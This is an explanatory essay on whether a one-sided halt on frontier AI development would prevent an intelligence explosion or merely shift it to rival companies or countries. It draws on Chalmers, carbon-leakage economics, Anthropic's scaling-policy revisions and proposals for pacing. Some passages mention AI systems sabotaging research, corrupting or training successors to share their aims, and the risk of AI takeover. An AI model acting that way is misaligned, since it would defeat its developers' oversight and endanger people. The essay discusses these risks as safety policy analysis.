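# Would a one-sided halt on frontier AI prevent an intelligence explosion or only move it to other developers?

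## What a halt is meant to prevent, and what leakage means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time and the work of building its successors. A halt stops that work, though existing models may stay in use. It is one-sided when one company or country stops regardless of what others decide. People who propose halts mostly want to avoid an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs when AI systems do the research that produces better ones. The standard objection to a one-sided halt is that other developers would continue and cause an intelligence explosion anyway.

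In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition presses each company and each country not to slow down alone. By November, the argument for stopping alone had an acronym, SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). The blogger Scott Alexander had come out against it, but *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that he still favours a global pause, so the dispute is over stopping alone.

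### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not arguing for a halt.

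Forty-five years later the philosopher David Chalmers set the reasoning out as premises that a critic could attack one at a time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.
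2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" here means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, and people should in time be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without any foresight, so designers with foresight ought to manage it faster. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods can't be extended to reach greater intelligence (a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain), but a learning algorithm can almost always be improved. The third premise repeats Good's reasoning,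 and the argument depends mostly on it. It requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain leads only to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, capability levels off about a fifth above where it started, without an intelligence explosion. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious of the structural obstacles but doubts that they would set in so early.

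The argument also works without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. It requires only one ability that helps build systems with more of that same ability. Chalmers's example is programming. The frontier employees' worry about automated AI research has the same form.

Chalmers qualifies every line of his argument for an intelligence explosion with the clause "absent defeaters". He defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from "manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems". The definition is deliberately narrow, because if a defeater were anything that stops an explosion, the conclusion would be close to trivial. A defeater must stop an explosion that is technically possible, so diminishing returns don't count, because under them the systems never had the capacity.

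Chalmers sorts defeaters into two groups. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a global war or other disaster, or a shortage of energy, money or other resources. Motivational defeaters arise when people or machines don't want the outcome, or want the opposite. "Disinclination and active prevention" are the two motivational defeaters in the paper, which mentions legal, financial and military means of prevention. Deliberate prevention such as a ban therefore counts as motivational, even though a company that wants to continue might see it as an unfavourable circumstance.

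Classing a halt as a motivational defeater makes sense if humanity is a single agent that might decide against the project. But a one-sided halt leaves other developers motivated, and the argument for an intelligence explosion needs only one developer who is able and willing to continue. Chalmers considers a similar reply about machines, that one AI+ that greatly values creating its successors would be enough to overcome everyone else's reluctance, at least if it came first. He still thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely.

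### Who stops, and what stops

The smallest halt applies to one company. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this individual restraint and describes two forms. (Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic, a frontier AI company, but writes in a personal capacity.) A developer "burning a lead" slows down or stops only as long as it can without falling behind, and spends the time on safety. A developer "dropping out of the race" stops even though it will fall behind. Burning a lead can turn into dropping out if it goes on long enough.

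A government can bind every company in its country. For example, the first option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) is for the United States to order a temporary stop to improvements in frontier models, including models that companies use only in-house. This halt would be collective among American companies, since none of them would lose ground to another, but one-sided in relation to Chinese companies, which it would not bind.

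Two or more states can also halt together. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. The broadest halt would bind everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that enforcement should be global because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere.

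Some proposals are designed to move along this scale, starting as lone halts without a commitment to stay stopped alone. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a company halt that ends if it fails to get others to stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development immediately and then negotiate with China. If the talks fail, the United States would resume as slowly as it safely can.

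Halts also differ in what they stop. Irving's company could end only its large training runs, or it could also end small-scale research into new capabilities. This matters because AI improves through both more computing power and better algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* observes that a limit on one lets progress continue through the other. Algorithms are harder to restrain because, according to Carlsmith, research is harder to monitor than chips. Even the AI Futures Project's full stop would leave room for some algorithmic progress. It would make companies spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers, which rules out frontier training, but human engineers could still find ways to run those models more cheaply.

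Running existing models is a separate matter. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined dialogue on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the supporter of a pause has to explain that today's chatbots would keep working. A stop to release would do very little to prevent an intelligence explosion, because AI systems can do AI research inside a company that sells nothing. Holding back release can even be part of a plan to go faster. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes Alexander's "plan C", in which the more careful companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of the rest as possible, work on making it safe, and release it at the last moment.

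Pacing is milder than any halt. The AI Futures Project defines it as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are built in a given jurisdiction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports pacing but opposes stopping.

### Leakage

Climate policy has a worked-out vocabulary for the objection that others will carry on. If one group of countries cuts its emissions, some of the cut may reappear abroad. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC (2007), defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. It describes two channels. Factories may move to places with laxer rules, and lower demand for fuel in the acting countries may bring its price down and lead others to burn more. At 100% the cut achieves nothing. Above that, the IPCC notes, the policy raises global emissions. (What economists have measured is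 a matter for the history of one-sided halts.)

For a halt in AI the same fraction would be:

*leakage = progress regained elsewhere ÷ progress prevented at home*

The channels have rough counterparts in AI too. Researchers, investors and customers can move to a company that is still training new models, and chips that the halted company stops buying become easier for others to get.

The analogy with carbon leakage needs two changes. First, emissions add up no matter who produces them, but AI capability does not. A rival that only catches up with the leader brings the world no closer to an intelligence explosion, so its progress counts as leakage only once it passes the point where the leader stopped. Second, carbon leakage covers only the extra emissions that a policy causes. An AI rival that doesn't change its plans might still make all the progress the leader gave up, some months later,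 so leakage in AI has to include that ordinary progress as well as any extra effort the halt provokes.

Suppose the leading developer stops in month 0, when it is on course to set off an intelligence explosion in month 18. Its nearest follower is twelve months behind and keeps moving at the leader's old pace. The table shows progress in months of work past the point where the leader stopped.

| Month | Leader, had it continued | Follower | Leakage |
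|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 months short | 0% |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| 18 | 18: explosion begins | 6 | 6/18, or 33% |
| 24 | – | 12 | 12/18, or 67% |
| 30 | – | 18: explosion begins | 100% |

Leakage is eventually total, but the halt still delays the explosion by a year, because by month 18, when the explosion would otherwise have begun, the follower has made up only a third of what the leader gave up. A leakage figure is therefore of little use unless it specifies a date.

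The numbers are invented, and the follower's steady pace is a simplifying assumption. A real follower might speed up after seeing the leader stop, or find copying easier than the leader found inventing. To eliminate the delay, the follower in this example would have to make thirty months' worth of progress in eighteen, which is five thirds of the leader's old pace from the first day. It would have to go faster still for the halt to backfire, as in the IPCC's leakage rates above 100%. A halt could also slow the follower. The AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to slow China as well, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to train on and less advanced algorithms to steal. A follower that depended on the leader in this way would arrive after month 30.

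### Three claims that people run together

The objection that others will carry on can mean at least three things. One is that a lone halt would not prevent an intelligence explosion, because somebody would eventually set it off. Another is that the explosion would come no later than it would have otherwise. The third is that a more reckless, more hostile, or less accountable developer would get there instead.

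In the timeline, it is true that the halt does not prevent the explosion, but false that it does not delay it. The reverse is impossible, because an explosion that arrives on schedule has not been prevented. The claim that a halt would cause no delay is therefore the stronger of the two and needs more evidence. To support the first claim, it is enough to show that some capable developer would keep going for as long as it takes. The second also requires that developer to finish by the date the leader would have.

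Carlsmith makes a rough calculation of whether a year's delay is worth having, assuming an idealised halt that holds everywhere. It weighs each year of waiting against the ordinary risks that a safe superintelligence might have removed: about a 0.75% chance of death for the average person, and perhaps a 0.1% chance of some other catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples civilisation. On those figures, waiting is worthwhile if each year lowers the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. That is a small reduction, but a one-sided halt would have more trouble achieving it, because the year helps only if the follower, who will now build the system, uses the safety work done in the meantime.

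The claim that a halt would leave frontier AI in worse hands compares two developers, so no leakage figure can settle it. The follower in month 30 might be more careful than the leader would have been in month 18, or much less careful. Chalmers reports an early version of the claim in a footnote. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy discussed whether the American government would try to prevent human-level AI, and agreed that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Amodei (2026) argues similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that declining to build the technology forgoes its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Neither argument depends on how long the foreign power would take.

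In ordinary debate, people often make the three claims together. *Three Points on AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that if the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up and companies would simply take on riskier strategies. The post doesn't say when they would catch up, so it could mean that a halt wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion or that it wouldn't even delay one. The prediction about riskier strategies belongs to the third claim. Someone could accept that the trailing companies would catch up, expect it to take two years, and still think the halt worthwhile. Someone else could expect them to catch up within weeks but doubt that they would be any more reckless than the companies that had stopped.

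## The view that a lone halt hands the lead to others

The first of the four main views on a one-sided halt is that a developer that stops gives up its place to somebody less careful or more dangerous. People apply this view to both companies and countries.

Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones could no longer study how to make AI safe. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying more bluntly that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Amodei (2026) discusses countries in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and calls stopping or pausing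 "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The strongest argument for this view is that the companies most likely to stop voluntarily are the ones most worried about the risks, so each voluntary halt leaves the frontier to people who worry less. If an intelligence explosion is coming anyway, a cautious developer that stops only reduces the number of developers who might handle it well.

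As a series of premises, the argument runs:

1. Other developers are able to reach an intelligence explosion without the one that stops. (Empirical.)
2. They would choose to continue. (Empirical.)
3. They would arrive soon enough that the delay would be worth little. (The date is empirical. The worth of a delay is partly a value judgement.)
4. They would build the technology less carefully, or put it to worse uses. (Empirical, apart from the judgement about which uses are worse.)
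5. The developer that stopped would lose most of its influence over what happens. (Empirical.)
6. A developer should do whatever leads to the best overall outcome, even if that means building something dangerous itself. (Moral.)
7. So a leading developer should not stop alone.

The moral premise is easy to overlook. Someone can accept every prediction in the list and still stop because they think it is wrong, whatever rivals do, to impose a risk of extinction on other people. Mowshowitz reports that Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, considers the case for refusing on such grounds reasonably strong.

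The argument also assumes that the leader would be more careful than its rivals, and this has to hold while the leader is racing them. A company that drops its safeguards to keep up is a less useful alternative to those rivals. Amodei comes close to accepting this. He believes that AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is consistent with his own argument, because a company that can't build the system safely gains little by building it first.

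### From a promise to pause to version 3.0

Anthropic did not hold this view at first. The first version of its policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each level required security measures before training and safeguards before release. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if capabilities outpaced these precautions. It defined scaling to include better algorithms as well as more computing power, so the promise covered frontier development as a whole.

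In a footnote, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the background risk against which it judged its own, because a dangerous model elsewhere would not make a dangerous model at Anthropic acceptable. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, describes the policy as a set of protocols that "we are unilaterally adopting".

Anthropic's policy had one narrow exception, which later widened, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the AI policy research organisation GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help to prevent it. From the second version of the policy onwards, Anthropic could also loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about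 to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

In the May 2025 text, Anthropic argued that if a rival was already creating a serious risk for the world, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In that case, the company would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and press the American government to regulate.

Whether the extra risk is small depends on how the disaster would happen. If the first intelligence explosion determines the outcome for everyone, a second dangerous system changes little. But if each system is a separate chance of disaster, a second one can nearly double the risk. For example, if two developers each run an independent 10% risk of catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 19%. Several developers can also each describe their own share of the risk as small, even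 though together they produce all of it.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause and separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The plans include maintaining its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. The recommendations describe what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, but it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it might relax if rivals did not match them, and now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

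Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the new version gives some reasons unrelated to rivals. Tests proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the precautions were also impossible for any single company to take alone. A RAND report on protecting model weights (the trained parameters a thief would need to run the model) describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

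A company with no competitors would have faced the same ambiguous tests and the same security problem, but it could have waited. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thought meeting the old standards for the most capable models would have required a pause, perhaps of years, or restrictions with much the same effect. Competition made waiting look unacceptable to Anthropic, though the company conceded that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones advance, had not yet arisen.

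### What the companies still promise about rivals

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in light of its competitors' behaviour. Two of its three commitments concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now, Anthropic looks for this ability in AI research. According to the July 2026 version, the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". These commitments therefore apply at about the point where an intelligence explosion would begin.

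| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can |
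| A competitor has a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The commitment for when Anthropic is ahead is an example of what Carlsmith calls burning a lead. The commitment for when every competitor is careful comes close to joint restraint. The table has no row for a careless rival close behind, which is the situation in the argument against lone halts. Anthropic also admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

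In April 2026, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. On its updates page, Anthropic (2026) calls this a clarification, because it had always been free to pause. The addition therefore describes only what the company may do, and would not satisfy a critic who wants a binding promise.

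Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, kept the table and the added sentence. It also narrowed the threshold for automated research. If AI progress stays constant or slows, Anthropic will not treat the threshold as crossed just because progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might well continue without speeding up.

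OpenAI reserved a similar freedom in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on severe risks, in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements. The change must not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's clause of May 2025 did not require it to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and could apply before the rival had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's version is therefore stricter on paper, but it still ties one company's standards to the behaviour of another. If a company lowers its safeguards to just above those of its most careless competitor, the next company can cite that lower standard to justify lowering its own.

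### Karnofsky's defence and Mowshowitz's criticism

Karnofsky says he can imagine circumstances that would call for a lone pause, and he has written some of them down privately. But he opposes promising in advance to pause, because he doubts that anyone can specify the right conditions years ahead. Whether a pause would help depends on the politics of the moment and on how convincing the evidence of danger is to outsiders. He also thinks the old policy gave Anthropic a bad incentive to conclude that a model wasn't dangerous if admitting the danger would trigger a ruinous pause.

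His prediction about the effects of a pause today is close to the pure form of the relocation argument. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat it as an opportunity, it would probably help rivals raise money and recruit, and Anthropic would look deluded. He adds that a company is more persuasive when it proposes a stop from a strong position, just as a chess player's offer of a draw is more credible when the player is winning.

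Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break its word, but he still considers it a broken promise. Employees had repeatedly told people that the policy bound the company, and people had relied on that, including when deciding whether to support Anthropic. He also thinks the new position goes well beyond the old exception. Under the second version of the policy, Anthropic might relax its safeguards if a rival had crossed a threshold, or was about to, and Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. Under the third, it is willing to cross the threshold first.

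His broader objection is that people can use a worse competitor to excuse almost anything. He writes, "Endorsing race logic and the impossibility of cooperation has its consequences." In his view, it makes other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety and emboldens people who want to move fast regardless of the danger.

The two men disagree less than the exchange suggests about what rivals would do tomorrow if Anthropic stopped. Mowshowitz argues that when a leading company predicts that everyone will keep racing, it helps to make the prediction true. That matters for the premise that others would choose to continue, because they decide partly on the basis of what the leader does. Williams and Freund share the worry. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, many of them modelled on it, and some might now cite its retreat as a reason to weaken theirs.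 Williams and Freund still mildly favoured the new version, because they had never expected Anthropic to keep the promise and preferred honesty about that. They also concluded that a company that regards the problem as one of collective action ought to push much harder for regulation, which Anthropic had been slow to do. Amodei has since done more of this, proposing pacing in September 2026 and principles for legislation in November.

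### When the rival is a country

When the argument is applied to countries, the concern is that a hostile state, rather than a careless company, will take the lead. The argument came up in Congress in April 2023, the month after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of technology, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. At a hearing of a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, Senator Mike Rounds said he saw more danger in pausing while competitors leapt ahead. Jason Matheny, the president of the research organisation RAND, doubted that countries could reach a verifiable pause agreement. Shyam Sankar, of the software company Palantir, warned against giving up an American advantage.

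Amodei combined the two versions in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company declined to build it, others would do so almost as quickly. He also argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw no way to persuade them to stop, given how valuable the technology is and how little anyone could do to enforce an agreement.

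However, less work could relocate under a national halt. It would stop all domestic developers at once, so customers and researchers who want to stay at the frontier would have to look abroad. American export controls already restrict the chips that Chinese developers can buy. The argument against a national halt therefore depends less on work moving and more on the foreign rival's own ability to continue, and on the claim that its government is the wrong one to have the technology.

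"Wrong" also means something different here. Anthropic's policy is mostly about weak safeguards, which could lead to misuse or loss of control over the AI. Amodei would still fear authoritarian states even if they controlled their systems perfectly. Someone who cares mainly about misalignment might prefer a careful developer in an authoritarian country to a reckless one in a democracy, while someone who cares mainly about political freedom would not. Both can say that a lone halt puts AI in worse hands, but they would want quite different evidence.

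The fear of China also does not rule out every delay. Amodei himself thinks the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In that form, the argument opposes a halt that is permanent or lasts longer than the lead.

### How a halted company's work would move

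If a leading developer stopped, a rival could continue at its old pace. The stronger claim is that the rival would speed up, because the leader's customers, investors, staff and computing power would move to it.

Customers would probably be slow to leave a developer that halted, because its existing models could stay in use. They would leave as rivals' newer models pulled ahead, and their spending would then fund those rivals' next training runs. Amodei says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead to act on its mission. This suggests that even short delays reduce a developer's revenue or lead, but it doesn't show how much of the loss went to competitors.

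Investors can move much faster, but in the closest recent case they responded well to a delay. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed the release of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and limited its own employees' use of the model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the delay could grow if Amodei was not satisfied with progress by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. This is weak evidence about a real halt, because Anthropic still expected to sell the model and investors may have read the news as a sign of how powerful it was. A company that announced it would build no better models would be asking its shareholders to accept something very different. Still, the episode counts against the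 idea that any unilateral caution drives capital away.

Staff who leave take unpublished knowledge with them, so even a few could help a rival. Researchers who want to build the most capable systems would have a reason to leave a company that had stopped. But restraint can also attract people. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates cite such practices to appear to fit in. A halt could have both effects, with cautious researchers staying or joining and the least cautious leaving. Rivals would then gain skilled people and lose some of the colleagues most likely to object to the work, which would support the premise that it moves to less careful developers.

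Of the halted company's resources, rented computing power could reach other developers soonest. If the company no longer needs the chips it rents for training, their owner will look for another customer, and other AI developers have the greatest demand. How fast this happens depends on the lease. The halted company could also keep the chips to serve customers or do safety research, if it could still afford them. A halt could therefore be designed to send less computing power to other developers, but the net cost to the company would rise as its revenue fell.

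These gains would have to be very large for the leader's halt to cause no delay. In the earlier example, they would have to raise the follower immediately to five thirds of the leader's old pace. Several rivals would also be competing for the same customers, staff and chips, so the nearest one would not gain everything the leader lost. The channels are a reason to expect a shorter delay than a rival's past pace implies, but they don't show that there would be no delay.

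### Underground and abroad

Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the nonprofit AI group EleutherAI, extended the argument from voluntary halts to compulsory ones. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), she argued that a pause imposed by some governments would push part of the work into illegal laboratories within their own countries. These laboratories could train models remotely on hardware in countries that had not joined the pause, and would presumably care less about safety than the legal companies they replaced. She expected the least safety-conscious researchers to go to work for companies in laxer countries, which they could do remotely without moving. Governments outside the pause would try to attract investment, and legal companies would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model.

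Belrose's argument is more worrying for supporters of a halt than the claim that others will continue, because it gives a reason to expect carelessness even if today's foreign and domestic rivals are no worse than the leader. A halt would leave the work to people and projects willing to evade it. Some of them would be hidden, so outsiders would know less about the most dangerous work than they did before the halt.

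She offered these as predictions, though, without estimating how much work would move. A handful of researchers on rented foreign chips would evade the pause but might not come near an intelligence explosion. Her argument holds only if hidden or foreign projects are large enough to reach the frontier before the governments that paused notice and respond. Cheaper hardware makes that easier over time, as she pointed out, so a pause that holds at first could still fail years later.

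## The view that a leader can slow down and stay ahead

Supporters of the second main view recommend what Carlsmith calls burning a lead. They accept that a leader that stays stopped will eventually be overtaken, and disagree mainly about how much time the leader has and when to use it.

### The surgical pause

Alexander described the idea in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), his summary of a written debate about pausing AI. The Future of Life Institute had asked for a six-month pause, starting immediately, but the debate's organisers couldn't find anyone to defend exactly that. Most people thought the companies needed longer than six months to prepare their next big training runs. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, creating a "compute overhang". When the pause ended, companies would make in one jump the progress they would otherwise have made gradually, with less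 chance to find problems in weaker systems first.

The surgical pause is an attempt to choose the timing and length better. It should start just before AI becomes dangerous, because safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from primitive ones, and it should last almost as long as the lead. In Alexander's example, the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West should pause for 1.9999 years. A single leading company could do this without a law or an agreement, although cooperation would give it more time.

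Amodei suggested a more cautious version in an early 2025 interview on the ChinaTalk podcast. He agreed that if the United States and China were level, an American slowdown would let China jump ahead. But if America were two years ahead, he said, "Maybe we can spend six months of those two years" on making its own systems safe. He wanted to create that lead through export controls, which hold China back without requiring American companies to go faster, though he acknowledged that the plan might be futile.

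He now describes a much smaller margin. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his November estimate that the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Anthropic had just delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. If Anthropic leads the next American company by three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of that lead, but only an eighth to a quarter of its lead over China. A country that delays therefore gives up a much smaller share of its lead than a company that delays alone.

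Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company has given up any of its lead. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have devoted those weeks to later stages of training anyway. Another reader thought an insider would expose a fake delay.

### Four ways to slow American companies

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, worked out a national version in August 2026. It describes four kinds of rule and proposes that the American government start with the simplest, then move to better ones that are harder to run.

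The simplest option is a full stop, in which all computing power is reserved for outside customers. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap that the government could impose today with little preparation. One weakness is that companies could generate training data in advance and use it as soon as the stop ended.

The next option is to set quotas for how companies use their computing power. For example, they could be required to spend at least 70% on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. They would keep earning money, but a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research because most projects involve both. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results from the safety share, with a few exceptions. A company that included capability research in that share would then pay for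 it alone but share the benefit with every competitor.

The publication rules might lead companies to keep their best models out of safety experiments to avoid revealing how they work. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety quota of about 5% and raise it once those rules were working. A company could also get around the customer quota by having a customer generate training data and send it back, so the rules would have to ban buying AI-generated data and training on customers' data.

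A third rule, which would replace the quotas, would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. The rule acts directly on the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, and it has the most effect when progress is fastest, because a nine-month-old model is then far behind the newest one. Anyone who doubts that AI can rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to have little downside. The rule would also delay when AI systems could sabotage research or train their successors to share their aims.

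Anthropic has adopted a much milder slowdown. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Nine months is at least three times as long as Amodei's proposal and almost twenty times as long as Anthropic's own wait.

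The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require companies to keep that chance below a limit, such as 1% a month. Slower progress is only a rough stand-in for lower risk. Under a cap, a company that caught a model trying to corrupt its successor would have a reason to withdraw that model, and rivals would have a reason to agree on safer designs even if they were less efficient. But the estimates would be subjective, so companies could lobby the assessors, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

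The 1% figure comes from a hypothetical case in which getting from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would take eighteen months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an AI takeover along the way. Careful regulation might reduce that chance to 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three frontier companies, that is roughly 1% per company per month. This is far looser than American aviation rules, which allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but the AI Futures Project thinks companies might still find it extremely hard to achieve.

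A monthly cap is flawed because total risk grows the longer development takes, which the illustration doesn't show. If the risks are independent, three companies that each run a 1% risk every month for eighteen months reach a total of about 42%. But the policy is meant to make development take longer. If it takes thirty months, the total is about 60%, and more than half of the intended safety gain is lost. Keeping the total to 40% would require lowering the monthly cap to just under 0.6% per company.

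All four rules depend on how long the United States can hold back without losing its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind, but that it would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, since it would have no newer American work to learn from. It concludes that the United States can gain about a year by acting alone, and that using that year well would substantially reduce the risk. If China were about to take the lead, the United States would speed up again.

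### What remains after the lead is spent

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks a lead of a few months matters less than the computing power behind it. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, and that at equal capability this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. The speed advantage is smaller because researchers can't divide their work neatly among more machines. So even if China caught up, American companies could move ahead again.

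That argument supports mild pacing better than it supports the AI Futures Project's quotas. By Parrack's figures, an American company could match its Chinese counterpart's total computing power with less than a third of its own. But the quotas would leave it 5% for capability research, or the equivalent of 10% if the safety work also produces some capability gains, as the AI Futures Project assumes. That is between 18% and 35% of the Chinese company's total computing power. A Chinese company that put half its computing power into research would have more for that purpose than the American one, and could also read the published safety results. America would still be losing its lead under the quotas, but more slowly than under a full stop.

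Parrack also suggests that a company might lose no time by pacing itself. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have each set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier company might avoid such setbacks. That is plausible for a modest slowdown, but a full stop might last a year, and no setback so far has delayed a company by close to that long.

### Slowing the world from one country

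If rivals depend on the leader's work, slowing the leader also slows the rivals. The newsletter essay *America First* points out that some people warn that China will overtake the United States if American companies slow down, yet also complain that it keeps up by copying American models. If the complaint is right, American companies might be able to slow progress everywhere by coordinating with each other, without a treaty.

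This coordination would be easier to arrange than an international agreement. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Western companies "can all be brought under the same law", but he saw relations between America and China as a kind of anarchy. But the companies probably couldn't do it all themselves. Amodei wrote in his September 2026 essay that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

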